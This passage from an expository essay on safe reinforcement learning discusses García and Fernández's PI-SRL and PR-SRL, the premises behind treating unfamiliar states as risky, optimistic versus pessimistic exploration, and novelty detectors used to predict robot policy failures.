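This worked better than recording everything the baseline did. The clone built that way had 600,000 cases and kept crashing the helicopter, whereas PI-SRL's copy had at most 49,735 and flew without crashing. Recording everything also failed in most pole-balancing trials, but it did about as well as PI-SRL's copy in car parking and the business simulation.

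The second stage tries to improve on the copy. Each episode goes as follows:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known state.
3. After the episode, the agent compares its total reward with that of the best episode so far. It learns nothing from the episode if the total is more than 5% worse.
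4. For each known state in a good episode, the agent computes δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x), where r is the reward, x′ the next state and V the estimated value. If δ is positive, the noisy action did better than expected and replaces the stored one.
5. The unknown states of a good episode join the case base, together with the baseline's actions.

Discarding bad episodes stops a crash from damaging the stored policy but does not prevent the crash itself. The set of states the agent knows expands in small steps and can also shrink, because old cases disappear when the agent stops using them.

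To set the threshold θ, the engineer runs the baseline once and averages the distance between each state and the next. A state therefore counts as known if it lies within about one ordinary step of a stored state. This gave thresholds of 0.01 for car parking, 0.02 for pole balancing, 0.3 for the helicopter and 100 for the business simulation.

Choosing σ is harder. The agent needs some noise to discover anything, but too much takes it far outside the known region. García and Fernández recommend starting at 0.0000009 and raising σ until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage. The user may therefore learn that σ is too high only from accidents.

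### Four simulated tasks

All four experiments were run in simulation, and each task included some randomness. García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which started from the same case base. They also compared it with the evolutionary method that had won the 2009 helicopter competition, and included a copy of the baseline among that method's starting networks.

| Task | What counts as failure | Lower noise levels | High noise level |
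|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | No collisions, little or no improvement | 78.8 collisions in 500 trials on average, highest reward |
| Pole balancing | Pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or cart leaves the track | Fewer failures, lower reward | 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, higher reward |
| Helicopter hovering | Crash | No crashes, weak performance | Some crashes, close to the best reward |
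| Business simulation | Losses above 10% of net assets | No bankruptcies, weak performance | Some bankruptcies, highest reward |

In the parking task, a car moving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle into a garage. The baseline took a longer route and averaged 4.75 points per trial, or about 2,375 over 500 trials. At the high noise level, PI-SRL found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned 3,053 points over 500 trials, but it collided in about one trial in six. Noise above this level led to more collisions and less reward.

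In pole balancing, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright for 10,000 steps. The failure rate at the high noise level more than halved after the first 4,000 trials. Early on, some stored cases were so close to states in which the pole falls that a slight change in an action could cause a failure. The reward favours an upright pole and a centred cart, so the stored cases gradually moved towards the centre and away from those states.

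The helicopter's reward is a penalty that grows with its distance from the target position. The figures are averages over ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. PI-SRL had no crashes at the three lowest noise levels, including zero. The best of these had a total penalty of 180 million, less than half the roughly 390 million that the baseline would have incurred at its average rate. The high noise level reduced the penalty to 75.7 million but led to some crashes. The evolutionary method had a slightly lower penalty, 71.3 million, but crashed considerably more often. Its crashes all came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later.

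In the business simulation, the agent set prices, advertising and eight other variables for a company competing with five others. The baseline made an average profit of 5.24 million euros per episode, and PI-SRL's copy of it made 4.02 million, almost a quarter less. At the high noise level, PI-SRL then earned more reward and had fewer bankruptcies than both rival methods over 100 episodes.

García and Fernández also started the second stage of the helicopter task from poorer case bases. PI-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy from one that crashed occasionally, though with more crashes during learning. When the initial case base crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved somewhat and then plateaued.

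### What the results owe to the baseline

The experiments show that PI-SRL works well as a whole. They are weaker evidence for its definition of risk, because PI-SRL differs from the other methods tested in several ways. For example, it could hand control to a safe baseline controller in the middle of an episode, while the other methods used the baseline only as a starting point. A direct test would keep the baseline and change only the rule for when to call it. Random calls at the same overall rate would be a useful comparison, since they did about as well as an anomaly detector when Trinh and colleagues tried them on CoinRun.

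García and Fernández concluded that the number of failures also depends on how close the known region lies to the error states, which distance from stored cases does not measure. The helicopter's stored cases were far from any crash from the start, so a small step into the unknown was nearly always harmless. In the parking task, the best route ran close to the obstacle, where a step of the same size could end in a collision. The definition assigns both steps a risk of 1. They add that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states, the algorithm will often enter error states while exploring.

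Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal (2019) reverse the comparison in *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity*, inferring the risk of a new state from its similarity to states already known to be risky. A new corridor would get a high risk if it looked like the head of the stairs, but not merely for being unfamiliar. Unlike PI-SRL, this method requires the agent to have some knowledge of risky states first.

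Another parking experiment tested the other half of the definition, that known states have risk 0. García and Fernández set σ to zero, so the agent did not explore, and raised the random noise in the car's steering from 0.1 to 0.3. The copied policy had caused no collisions at 0.1. At 0.3, the car hit the wall repeatedly, even though the baseline still took over in unknown states. With still more noise, it collided in every episode.

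The stored cases and the threshold had not changed, so the same states still counted as known. Their risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense had risen because the car could now hit the wall by chance from known states. The value of 0 was correct only for the conditions in which the agent had built its case base. García and Fernández list detecting known states that can lead directly to an error state as possible future work.

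### Asking for help before the threshold

García and Fernández corrected the risk function in their survey. They argued that risk should start to rise before the threshold θ, because an agent that calls the baseline only after crossing it may call too late. They credit a progressive function of this kind to work they published with a colleague in 2013. Their 2019 paper, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it reaches an unknown state, so the teacher takes over but can only postpone the crash.

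Their new algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. If d is the distance to the nearest stored case, then

risk(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = k(d/θ − 1) + 1

The parameter k sets the steepness. The final + 1 moves the curve to the left, so that risk is already 73% at the threshold. (The paper prints the equation with the opposite sign, which would move the curve to the right. The version here follows the paper's description and the pattern of its results.) At every step, the baseline chooses the action with a probability equal to this risk. Otherwise, the agent takes its stored action plus noise.

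| Distance as a share of θ | Old function | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 38% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

With k = 6, if an agent spends three steps at 80% of the threshold, there is an 83% chance that the baseline acts at least once. Under the old function, the baseline would not have acted.

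A gradual curve also introduces a new danger, because the agent sometimes keeps control beyond the threshold, where the old function would always have handed control to the baseline. Shifting the curve to the left reduces this danger. At k = 12, the agent explored in about 122 unknown states per helicopter episode with the unshifted curve and in about 47 with the shifted one. However, the shift also makes the baseline act more often in known states, about 739 times per episode instead of 483.

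García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on the helicopter and the business simulation, again with ten runs of each. They kept σ at the level at which PI-SRL had earned its best reward but also failed. With the shifted curve, there were no crashes or bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6, but some of both at k = 12. The reward at k = 6 was similar to PI-SRL's, and it was lower at k = 1 and 3. With the unshifted curve, the helicopter still crashed, although at k = 6 it crashed less often than under PI-SRL.

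This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones because both algorithms use the same baseline and the same noise. It supports the argument that PI-SRL handed over control too late. However, the baseline also acts more often with the gradual curve. It acted in about 667 of the 6,000 steps (11%) in a PI-SRL episode, compared with about 1,078 (18%) with the unshifted curve at k = 12, and it acts even more often at lower values of k. Some of the improvement may come from letting a safe controller fly more of the time, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of better timing.

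The results also depended on the quality of the baseline controller. When García and Fernández substituted a controller that crashed occasionally, PR-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy, but it no longer avoided every crash. It crashed much less often than PI-SRL, and less often than the controller. With a controller that crashed constantly, both algorithms performed much worse.

García and Fernández interpret the graded number in two ways. In their abstract, they present it as a way to identify the probability of ending in failure from a given state. They also make the weaker claim that not knowing what to do "increases the probability of ending up in trouble". But when they explain the formula, they say that a high-risk state is one in which the agent does not know what action to take, and that it need not be dangerous. There they interpret the number as the probability that the agent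 will treat the state as unknown.

The experiments fit this last reading. PR-SRL starts with an empty case base, so every state in its first episode is unknown and has the maximum risk of 1. The baseline flies the whole episode, and at k = 6 the helicopter did not crash in that episode or any later one. The maximum risk was wrong as a crash prediction throughout the first episode, but it correctly determined which controller should fly.

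## The assumptions behind treating the unknown as dangerous

In García and Fernández's helicopter experiments, treating every unknown state as maximally risky helped prevent crashes, even though the risk values were wrong as predictions. Whether this rule would help another agent depends on where the dangerous states are and which controller handles them best. The best reason to expect danger in unknown states is how an agent gathers its experience.

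### The argument from survival

If the delivery robot's records contain only runs that ended safely, they include no error states, so every error state must be among the states the robot has not visited. Suppose a building has 1,000 places, 20 of which are fatal, and the robot has passed through 500 of them unharmed. All 20 fatal places are then among the other 500, where they make up 4% of the places, compared with 2% in the whole building and zero among the places the robot has visited. We can conclude this without knowing what makes a place fatal.

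The argument shows where the error states are, but not that most unknown states are dangerous, since 480 of the 500 unvisited places are harmless. It is also of little use for states where an accident is possible but not certain. If a corridor has a 1% risk of an accident on each pass, the robot has a 61% chance of driving through it 50 times without one. As a rule of thumb, n safe passes rule out only a risk above about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 6% after 50 passes and 0.3% after 1,000. Evidence that a state is safe therefore builds up gradually over many visits, but PI-SRL can count a state as known after a single visit.

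In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The agents often performed better than the policy that had produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favoured staying upright. The researchers found similar results with several algorithms and dozens of datasets.

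A small grid world shows how this can happen. The true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recorded runs that touched lava stopped early, while the others continued to the end of the episode. The pessimistic offline agent assumed that any run shorter than a full episode had the lowest possible return. It therefore favoured actions that kept it among recorded states for a long time, and these led to the key. All three false rewards produced the same successful policy.

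An agent that copied the recorded actions failed in the same grid world. It chose familiar actions one at a time, and these could include the first moves of a run that ended in lava. The pessimistic agent was protected because it planned to stay among recorded states, which is a stricter condition than being in one now. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with enough data has only a small chance of leaving the recorded states, if the data cover what the best policy would do. They conclude that offline learning is safe as long as the data contain only safe states.

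Whether that condition holds depends on who collected the data. It plausibly holds for records from skilled operators, or from systems in which somebody steps in before an accident, but it fails for records that include crash tests. Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in a dataset can conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour.

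### Three premises

The argument from survival supports only part of the case for handing over control in unknown states. The full argument has three premises:

1. No known state is dangerous.
2. Nearby states call for similar actions, so a stored action is reliable close to the state where the agent stored it, and only there.
3. In a state that is new to both, the fallback policy is safer than the agent.

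If all three assumptions are true, the agent is safe in known states, has no reliable action of its own in unknown states, and should let the fallback policy act there.

### Premise one: no known state is dangerous

Chance hazards are a counterexample to the assumption that danger comes from unfamiliarity, because they can occur in states the agent knows well. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call them domain risks, meaning bad outcomes that could have been better even if the agent had taken the same action in the same state. One of their examples is an agent that randomly slips and falls.

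If each of the delivery robot's morning trips across the loading bay has a 0.1% chance of ending in a collision with a forklift, the chance of at least one collision over 250 working days is 22%. The robot's distance from its stored cases is close to zero every morning, including any morning when it collides. When García and Fernández increased the steering noise in their parking experiment, the car likewise hit the wall from known states.

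García and Fernández suggested a mechanism that would detect known states that can lead directly to an error state. This would fix the premise, but it would lose the advantage of not having to identify the error states. Distance from stored cases can't be used to identify them, so the mechanism would need another source of information, such as past accidents or a model of the forklifts.

The best reply is to weaken the premise to say that known states have some risk, but less than unknown ones. Chance hazards also occur in unfamiliar places, where ignorance adds to the risk. If forklifts cause a 0.1% risk of harm in both a familiar loading bay and a new one, and not knowing the new bay adds 2 percentage points, the new bay is 21 times as dangerous.

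This reply assumes that chance hazards are about equally common in familiar and unfamiliar states, which may not be true. A delivery robot spends most of its time where people and machinery are, so its familiar states could include the most hazardous places in the building, while many of the rooms it has never entered are empty.

### Premise two: nearby states call for similar actions

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, object that García and Fernández's measure relies on nearby states being similarly safe, which may not always be true. García and Fernández describe this assumption as a general principle of learning from limited experience, but accept that some environments are not smooth enough for it. They also concede that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems, and they tested only tasks in which that distance had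 already worked.

Near an edge, an action that is safe in one state can be fatal in another close by. Suppose a staircase begins at 8.5 metres and the robot moves in steps of 10 centimetres. A step forward from 8.39 metres leaves it on the floor, but a step forward from 8.41 metres, only 2 centimetres further on, takes it over the edge.

A harmless change can alter the robot's camera image more than a dangerous one. Suppose the camera records 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Repainting a wall that fills half the picture changes 5,000 pixels by 0.4 each, which moves the image by a distance of 0.4 × √5,000, or about 28. A child's hand on the floor changes 20 pixels by 0.8 each, a distance of about 3.6. With a threshold of 10, the robot would call for help at the wall and drive on towards the hand. No threshold gets both right, as with the three stored cases in the corridor.

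Plaut and colleagues use a graded version of the premise, which they call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let πᵐ(s) be the action a mentor would take there. They assume that some number L exists such that, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, in state s, takes the action the mentor would have taken in s′. The right side is L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.5 per metre, borrowing an action from a state 10 centimetres away changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points. Reliability therefore declines gradually with distance, with no sharp cutoff.

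Both actions on the left side are evaluated in the same state, so two nearby states can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, as long as the action borrowed from one works nearly as well in the other as the mentor's own choice there. This makes the assumption weaker than the one Mitta and colleagues criticise.

The cliff edge can still violate the assumption, depending on how much margin the mentor leaves. If the mentor steps forward at 8.39 metres and stops at 8.41, L has to be at least 50 per metre. If the mentor keeps stepping forward right up to 8.40 metres, the last point from which a step is safe, no finite L is large enough. But if the mentor never steps forward from beyond 8.30 metres, copying that step is fatal only in states more than 10 centimetres from any state where the mentor would take it, and an L of 10 per metre is enough.

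Plaut and colleagues also refine what counts as familiar. Their algorithm measures the distance to earlier states in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. If the robot stands at 8.41 metres and proposes a step forward, a nearby state in which the mentor stopped doesn't count. The nearest state that could count is 11 centimetres away.

They answer the general objection by saying that distance need not be physical. On an X-ray, a spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs a way to find its distance from the relevant earlier states, not the encoding or the value of L.

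This makes the premise easier to defend but harder to apply. A suitable distance must be large wherever a small physical change alters which action is safe, so whoever supplies it needs some knowledge of the hazards. Features learned from past rewards may not be enough, as the CoinRun agent's insensitivity to the coin suggests. Plaut and colleagues recognise that detecting unfamiliar states is "far from trivial" but consider it easier than constructing the full encoding. Some assumption of this kind is also unavoidable. They report that without local generalization an agent cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is otherwise easy to learn.

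### Premise three: the fallback policy is safer

García and Fernández acknowledge that their baseline controller cannot show the correct action in every state. They require only that its actions be safer than random exploration.

That is a low standard, because random exploration is not the only alternative. The agent could also repeat the action from its nearest stored case without noise, or take the action its network rates highest. Handing over control helps only if the fallback policy is safer than what the agent would otherwise do.

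The argument from survival gives weak support here. A baseline controller's safety record covers the states it reaches when it has control from the start. An exploring agent may leave those states and hand over control in one that is new to both of them, and the record contains no direct evidence about that state. For example, a helicopter controller that has always hovered upright may never have had to recover from a steep tilt.

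Even for stopping, the simplest fallback, safety depends on the situation. Stopping is sensible in front of a glass wall but dangerous in the path of a reversing lorry. Cutting a helicopter's engine in flight would be worse than almost anything else the agent might do.

The best reply is that a controller can already have the right response to a state it has never encountered. An engineer who writes a hovering controller uses knowledge of how helicopters move, and a rule such as "tilt against the drift" applies in many positions absent from the recorded flights. The engineer can also test the controller in a simulator from deliberately awkward starting positions. Neither is possible if the fallback policy is another network trained on the same flights as the agent, because it is likely to share the agent's gaps.

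Premise three is therefore a claim about a particular pair of controllers. An engineer can test it by starting both in the same unfamiliar states and comparing their failures. This test isn't possible for some tasks because, as García and Fernández point out, not every domain has a safe baseline controller.

### The same test with opposite signs

The three premises concern what to do when a state is unknown. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), a well-known algorithm, detects unknown situations similarly but responds in the opposite way. It divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown, and its agent plans as if every unknown pair gave the highest possible reward.

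The algorithm works as follows:

1. In the agent's model, each unknown pair pays the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state that keeps paying it.
2. The agent computes the best plan in this model for the next T steps and follows it.
3. If the plan includes an unknown pair, the agent tries it and records what happens.
4. After enough tries, the pair becomes known, and the model uses the observed reward and transition frequencies instead.

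The agent's plan is therefore either nearly optimal in the real world or likely to produce new information. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this to prove that the agent achieves near-optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With N states, T steps, rewards up to Rₘₐₓ and a permitted error of ε, their proof treats a state-action pair as known only after more than (4NTRₘₐₓ/ε)³ tries. For 10 states, 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 64 billion tries of each pair. This is a worst-case figure, but no physical robot could reach it.

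*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of division to make an agent pessimistic. The agent learns a model of the world from a fixed record, then adds a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. In the model, every unknown state-action pair leads to HALT. A pair is unknown unless the model's prediction of its outcome is guaranteed to be accurate, so a pair that the model predicts correctly may still count as unknown.

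*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a practical test: train several models on the same data and treat a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined run with no further reward instead of a large penalty. That discourages the agent only if continuing is worth more than zero.

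Suppose the robot can spend ten steps in a known corridor, earning 0.6 points per step for a total of 6, or open an unknown door. An R-MAX agent with a maximum reward of 1 per step values the door at 10 points and opens it, while a MOReL agent with the same information about the door and a penalty of 1 per step values it at −10 and stays in the corridor.

The choice between optimism and pessimism about the unknown should depend first on whether the agent can learn from the result. An exploring robot that opens a door and finds only a cupboard loses a few steps and corrects its model. An offline agent can't open the door during training, so nothing corrects its optimism before it is deployed.

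It also matters whether the agent can recover from a bad result, because a longer future increases both the value of information and the harm from an irreversible error. Suppose the door has a 10% chance of leading to a shortcut worth an extra 0.4 points per step, and otherwise the robot loses 2 points. If H steps remain, the expected gain from opening it is 0.04H − 1.8, which is positive when H is greater than 45. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the robot falls down a shaft and permanently loses the 0.6 points it earns per step. The expected gain becomes 0.04H − 0.06H − 1.6, which is negative for any H.

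Brafman and Tennenholtz recognised this limit. In one of their examples, as in "Heaven or Hell", a wrong first action leads to a state of very low value. They therefore judge their agent against the best average reward that a policy can guarantee from the worst starting state, and consider their results interesting mainly when every state can be reached from every other.

Pessimism has its own cost when the best policy has to pass through unknown pairs. Kidambi and colleagues limit the loss from this source to

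(2Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

where T is now the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss could never exceed 200 in any case. If the best policy needs an unknown action after 10 steps, the limit is about 181, which guarantees almost nothing. If it needs one only after 500 steps, the limit is about 1.3.

In experiments, MOReL achieved the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, while the best earlier method led in 5. These results support pessimism for agents that learn from fixed records, but they do not show that the states MOReL avoided were harmful. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower limit on its value in the real world. This guarantee makes the penalty useful whether or not the avoided states are harmful.

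### When ignorance makes no difference

Decision theory gives a more basic objection to treating ignorance as danger, which is that an agent can choose a safe action without knowing how the world works. If several models fit its experience and one action is safe in all of them, the agent can take that action. Its ignorance raises the lowest risk it can achieve only if no action is safe in all the models.

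The table gives three invented situations. In each, the robot considers two models equally likely, and the figures are the probabilities of an accident under the first model and the second.

| Situation | The two models | Drive on | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor with an odd floor | Vinyl or rubber | 0.1% or 0.1% | 0.1% or 0.1% |
| A gap that may contain glass | Open or glazed | 0.1% or 60% | 0.1% or 0.1% |
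| A lorry with signals the robot cannot interpret | Reversing towards the robot or crossing ahead of it | 0.1% or 60% | 60% or 0.1% |

The robot lacks knowledge in all three situations. In the corridor, its ignorance does not affect the risk. At the gap, driving on carries an average risk of 30%, but stopping is safe under both models. Ignorance is therefore dangerous there only if the robot's policy is to drive on, and a robot that stops needs more information only to save time. Ignorance makes danger unavoidable only with the lorry, where both actions carry an average risk of 30% and learning which model is true would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

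Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that makes the role of disagreement precise. Let ξ(m) be the probability the agent gives to model m, and R(m) the expected return of a policy if m is true. The value of the policy is

U = (1/β) log Σ ξ(m) exp(β R(m))

where the sum covers all the models. A negative β makes the agent averse to uncertainty about the model, and a positive β makes it seek such uncertainty. As β approaches zero, U approaches the ordinary average.

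Suppose a familiar course returns 4 points under both of two equally likely models, while an unfamiliar course returns 10 under one and 0 under the other. The familiar course is worth 4 whatever β is, because the models agree about it. The unfamiliar course is worth 2.8 to a cautious agent (β = −0.2), 5 to a neutral one (β = 0) and 7.2 to a risk-seeking one (β = 0.2), so only the cautious agent rejects it. If both models had predicted 5 points for the unfamiliar course, all three agents would have accepted it, however new it was.

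In a grid-world test, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found that agents with a more positive β explored too much and lost more reward. Cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in how often they fell. The agents' uncertainty about the grid declined as they gathered experience, so caution had little chance to affect their behavior.

Mitta and colleagues apply a similar idea directly to safety. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over how each action changes the state and uses it to calculate the expected risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, along with the uncertainty around that risk. Suppose an action can lead only to a safe or an unsafe state, and the agent's belief is equivalent to 9 safe outcomes and 1 unsafe one. The expected risk is 10%, but under the inequality they use, the agent can be 90% confident only that the true risk is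 below 37%. With 900 safe outcomes and 100 unsafe ones, the expected risk is still 10%, but the limit falls to 13%. An agent with less experience is less certain of the risk, but risk is still what it measures. The agent must be able to tell which nearby states are unsafe, so the method would not help a robot whose sensors register a staircase as more corridor.

The best argument for a novelty alarm is that the agent's models may all be wrong. Several networks trained on the old building might all predict open space in front of the glass wall. Their agreement would be misleading, and distance from the training data could be the only warning. This justifies caution in some states where the models agree, but it does not make every such state dangerous.

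### A tenfold risk with mostly false alarms

Unfamiliarity can raise risk considerably and still be a poor guide to individual failures. Suppose a robot passes through 900 familiar states and 100 unfamiliar ones, and fails in 1% of the familiar states and 10% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| No failure | 891 | 90 | 981 |

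Here, an unfamiliar state is ten times as likely as a familiar one to lead to failure, so unfamiliarity does raise risk. But an alarm that goes off in every unfamiliar state gives a false alarm 90 times out of 100, and it misses the 9 of the 19 failures that happen in familiar states.

If stopping always prevents the failure, 100 stops prevent 10 failures, so such an alarm is still worth having when a failure is more than ten times as bad as a stop. This is easily true for a robot that loses a minute by stopping and might otherwise fall on somebody.

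If the alarm hands control to a fallback policy instead, the benefit depends on premise three. A fallback policy that fails in 2% of the unfamiliar states reduces total failures from 19 to 11, but one that fails in 15% of them increases the total to 24, even though the alarm is unchanged.

The share of failures that the alarm catches also depends on how often the robot enters an unfamiliar state. If only 10 of the 1,000 states were unfamiliar, the alarm would catch about 9% of the failures. If 500 were unfamiliar, it would catch about 91%. In both cases, an unfamiliar state would still be ten times as risky as a familiar one, and nine out of ten alarms would be false.

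## How well unfamiliarity predicts failure

The numbers in the example with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar states were invented, but researchers have measured real ones in experiments with robot arms. Most of these arms learned by imitation, and the researchers usually count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't finish its task. Such a failure is less serious than an error state, since a robot can fail to fold a towel without hurting anyone.

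### Failure rates in changed surroundings

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained policies on human demonstrations and ran them both in ordinary conditions and after a change. The policies used diffusion or flow matching, two similar methods that turn random noise into a plan for the next several actions. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through each run. In a towel-folding task with a pair of real robot arms, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In a second real task, wiping up a spill, they supplied a green towel, although the demonstrations had included only white and grey ones.

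| Task | Failures in ordinary conditions | Failures after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a bin (simulated) | 2% | 16% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms (simulated) | 15% | 37% |
| Assembling a frame for a tool (simulated) | 23% | 47% |
| Folding a towel (real) | 4% | 42% |
| Wiping up a spill (real) | 18% | 48% |

The simulated figures come from 1,000 ordinary and 2,000 changed runs of each task, and the real ones from 50 of each. Failures were two to about ten times as frequent in the changed runs, which supports the weaker version of the claim, that unfamiliarity raises risk. The tenfold figure, for the towel, rests on only two failures in ordinary conditions. But in every row, more than half of the changed runs succeeded, so an alarm that went off in all of them would have been false more often than not.

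How much failure rates rise depends on what has changed. In *EQC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks in seven ways. One was π₀, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The other was π₀ retrained with their own method, EqC. Neither had trained on the altered tasks.

| What changed | Failures of π₀ | Failures of π₀ with EqC |
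|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 6% |
| Lighting | 20% | 15% |
| Random noise in the images | 21% | 26% |
| Background | 22% | 17% |
| Layout of the objects | 30% | 27% |
| Wording of the instruction | 39% | 45% |
| Position of the camera | 84% | 38% |
| Starting position of the robot | 93% | 61% |

Random noise alters the whole image, yet π₀ still succeeded in about four out of five runs. It failed in most runs when the camera was moved. The benchmark does not make the changes equal in size, so the table can't show which kind is worst for a given amount of novelty. It does show that the same change can be much riskier for one policy than for another. The moved camera was new to both policies, but one failed more than twice as often. A detector that looked only at the images could not have distinguished these two cases.

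### Four novelty measures

García and Fernández used the distance to the nearest stored state. Current systems mostly use neural networks instead, because straight-line distances between camera images mean little.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network receives the current state, often together with the proposed action, and the novelty measure is how much their outputs differ. Training makes the outputs agree on the data, but they can still differ elsewhere. The measure fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as they might in front of the glass wall. It is also slow. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports that an ensemble of five took 8.2 milliseconds per decision on a real robot, compared with 2.6 for a single evidential network (described below).

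*Random network distillation* (RND) needs only two networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change, so it maps every input to an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second, f, trains to reproduce those lists on familiar data. The novelty of an input x is the distance between the two outputs:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The network f is trained to copy the network g on familiar inputs, and the score is the distance between their outputs. Suppose g gives (0.3, −1.2) for some input. If f gives (0.3, −1.1), the score is 0.1, and the input is probably familiar. If f gives (0.9, −0.4), the score is 1.0, which suggests the input is unfamiliar. However, f may also match g on an unfamiliar input, which would then get a low score. If f is too small to copy g, it may get familiar inputs wrong, so Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot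 Policies*, gave f six layers and g four.

A *density estimate* measures how probable an observation is under a model of the familiar data. Xu and colleagues devised one called logpZO. It learns a transformation that should turn familiar observations into standard random noise, then scores each observation by the squared length of its transformed version. A large score means the observation is improbable.

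Density estimates can react strongly to harmless random noise, because small deviations add up over many inputs. Suppose a simple model treats an image as 1,000 independent readings, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For familiar images, the sum of the squared readings averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a grainier camera raises the standard deviation of each reading to 1.1, the average sum rises to 1,210. That is nearly five standard deviations above the familiar average, although a robot using the camera should act exactly as before.

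An *evidential network* estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass. Shithil and Liu's network takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the risk of a safety violation. It returns four numbers: the prediction m, and three others, ν, α and β, from which they calculate the epistemic uncertainty:

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1))

Here β/(α − 1) is the estimated variance due to chance, and ν works roughly like the number of observations behind the prediction. If the chance variance is 1, a ν of 4 gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25, and a ν of 0.5 gives 2. During training, a penalty of |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target, discourages high values of ν and α wherever the prediction is wrong.

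That penalty applies only to the training data. Whether ν is small in a state far from the data depends on how the network happens to generalise. The formula also multiplies by the chance variance, so noisier outcomes raise the epistemic uncertainty even when ν stays the same.

All of these measures depend on the features they receive. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score could miss a visible hazard, much as the CoinRun agent's features left out the coin.

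### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural unit, so an engineer needs data to decide what score is too high. Both Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues set this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that here requires data only from successful runs.

In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these. The highest score in another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, whatever the score measures. Since scores often rise and fall with the stages of a task, both groups also used thresholds that vary during the run. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful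 runs at that moment plus a margin, chosen so that at most 5% of successful runs should ever cross the threshold.

The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A score that was the same in every state would never exceed its threshold, so it would miss every failure. Small samples also weaken the guarantee. With ten successful runs, which is all Römer and colleagues had for each of their real tasks, the lowest false-alarm rate the simple method can guarantee is 1 in 11.

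A more serious problem for a novelty alarm is that the guarantee covers only runs under the same conditions as the calibration. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary runs on a real robot and then changed the surroundings, most methods flagged most runs, and in some cases nearly every successful run set off an alarm. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the changed surroundings worked better, but somebody has to watch the robot succeed there several times before setting them, and an alarm for unfamiliar states is meant to be used before then.

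Shithil and Liu set their thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The failed runs give direct evidence about missed failures, but collecting them requires causing failures. Raising or lowering both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% in each of their tasks.

### Learning only from success

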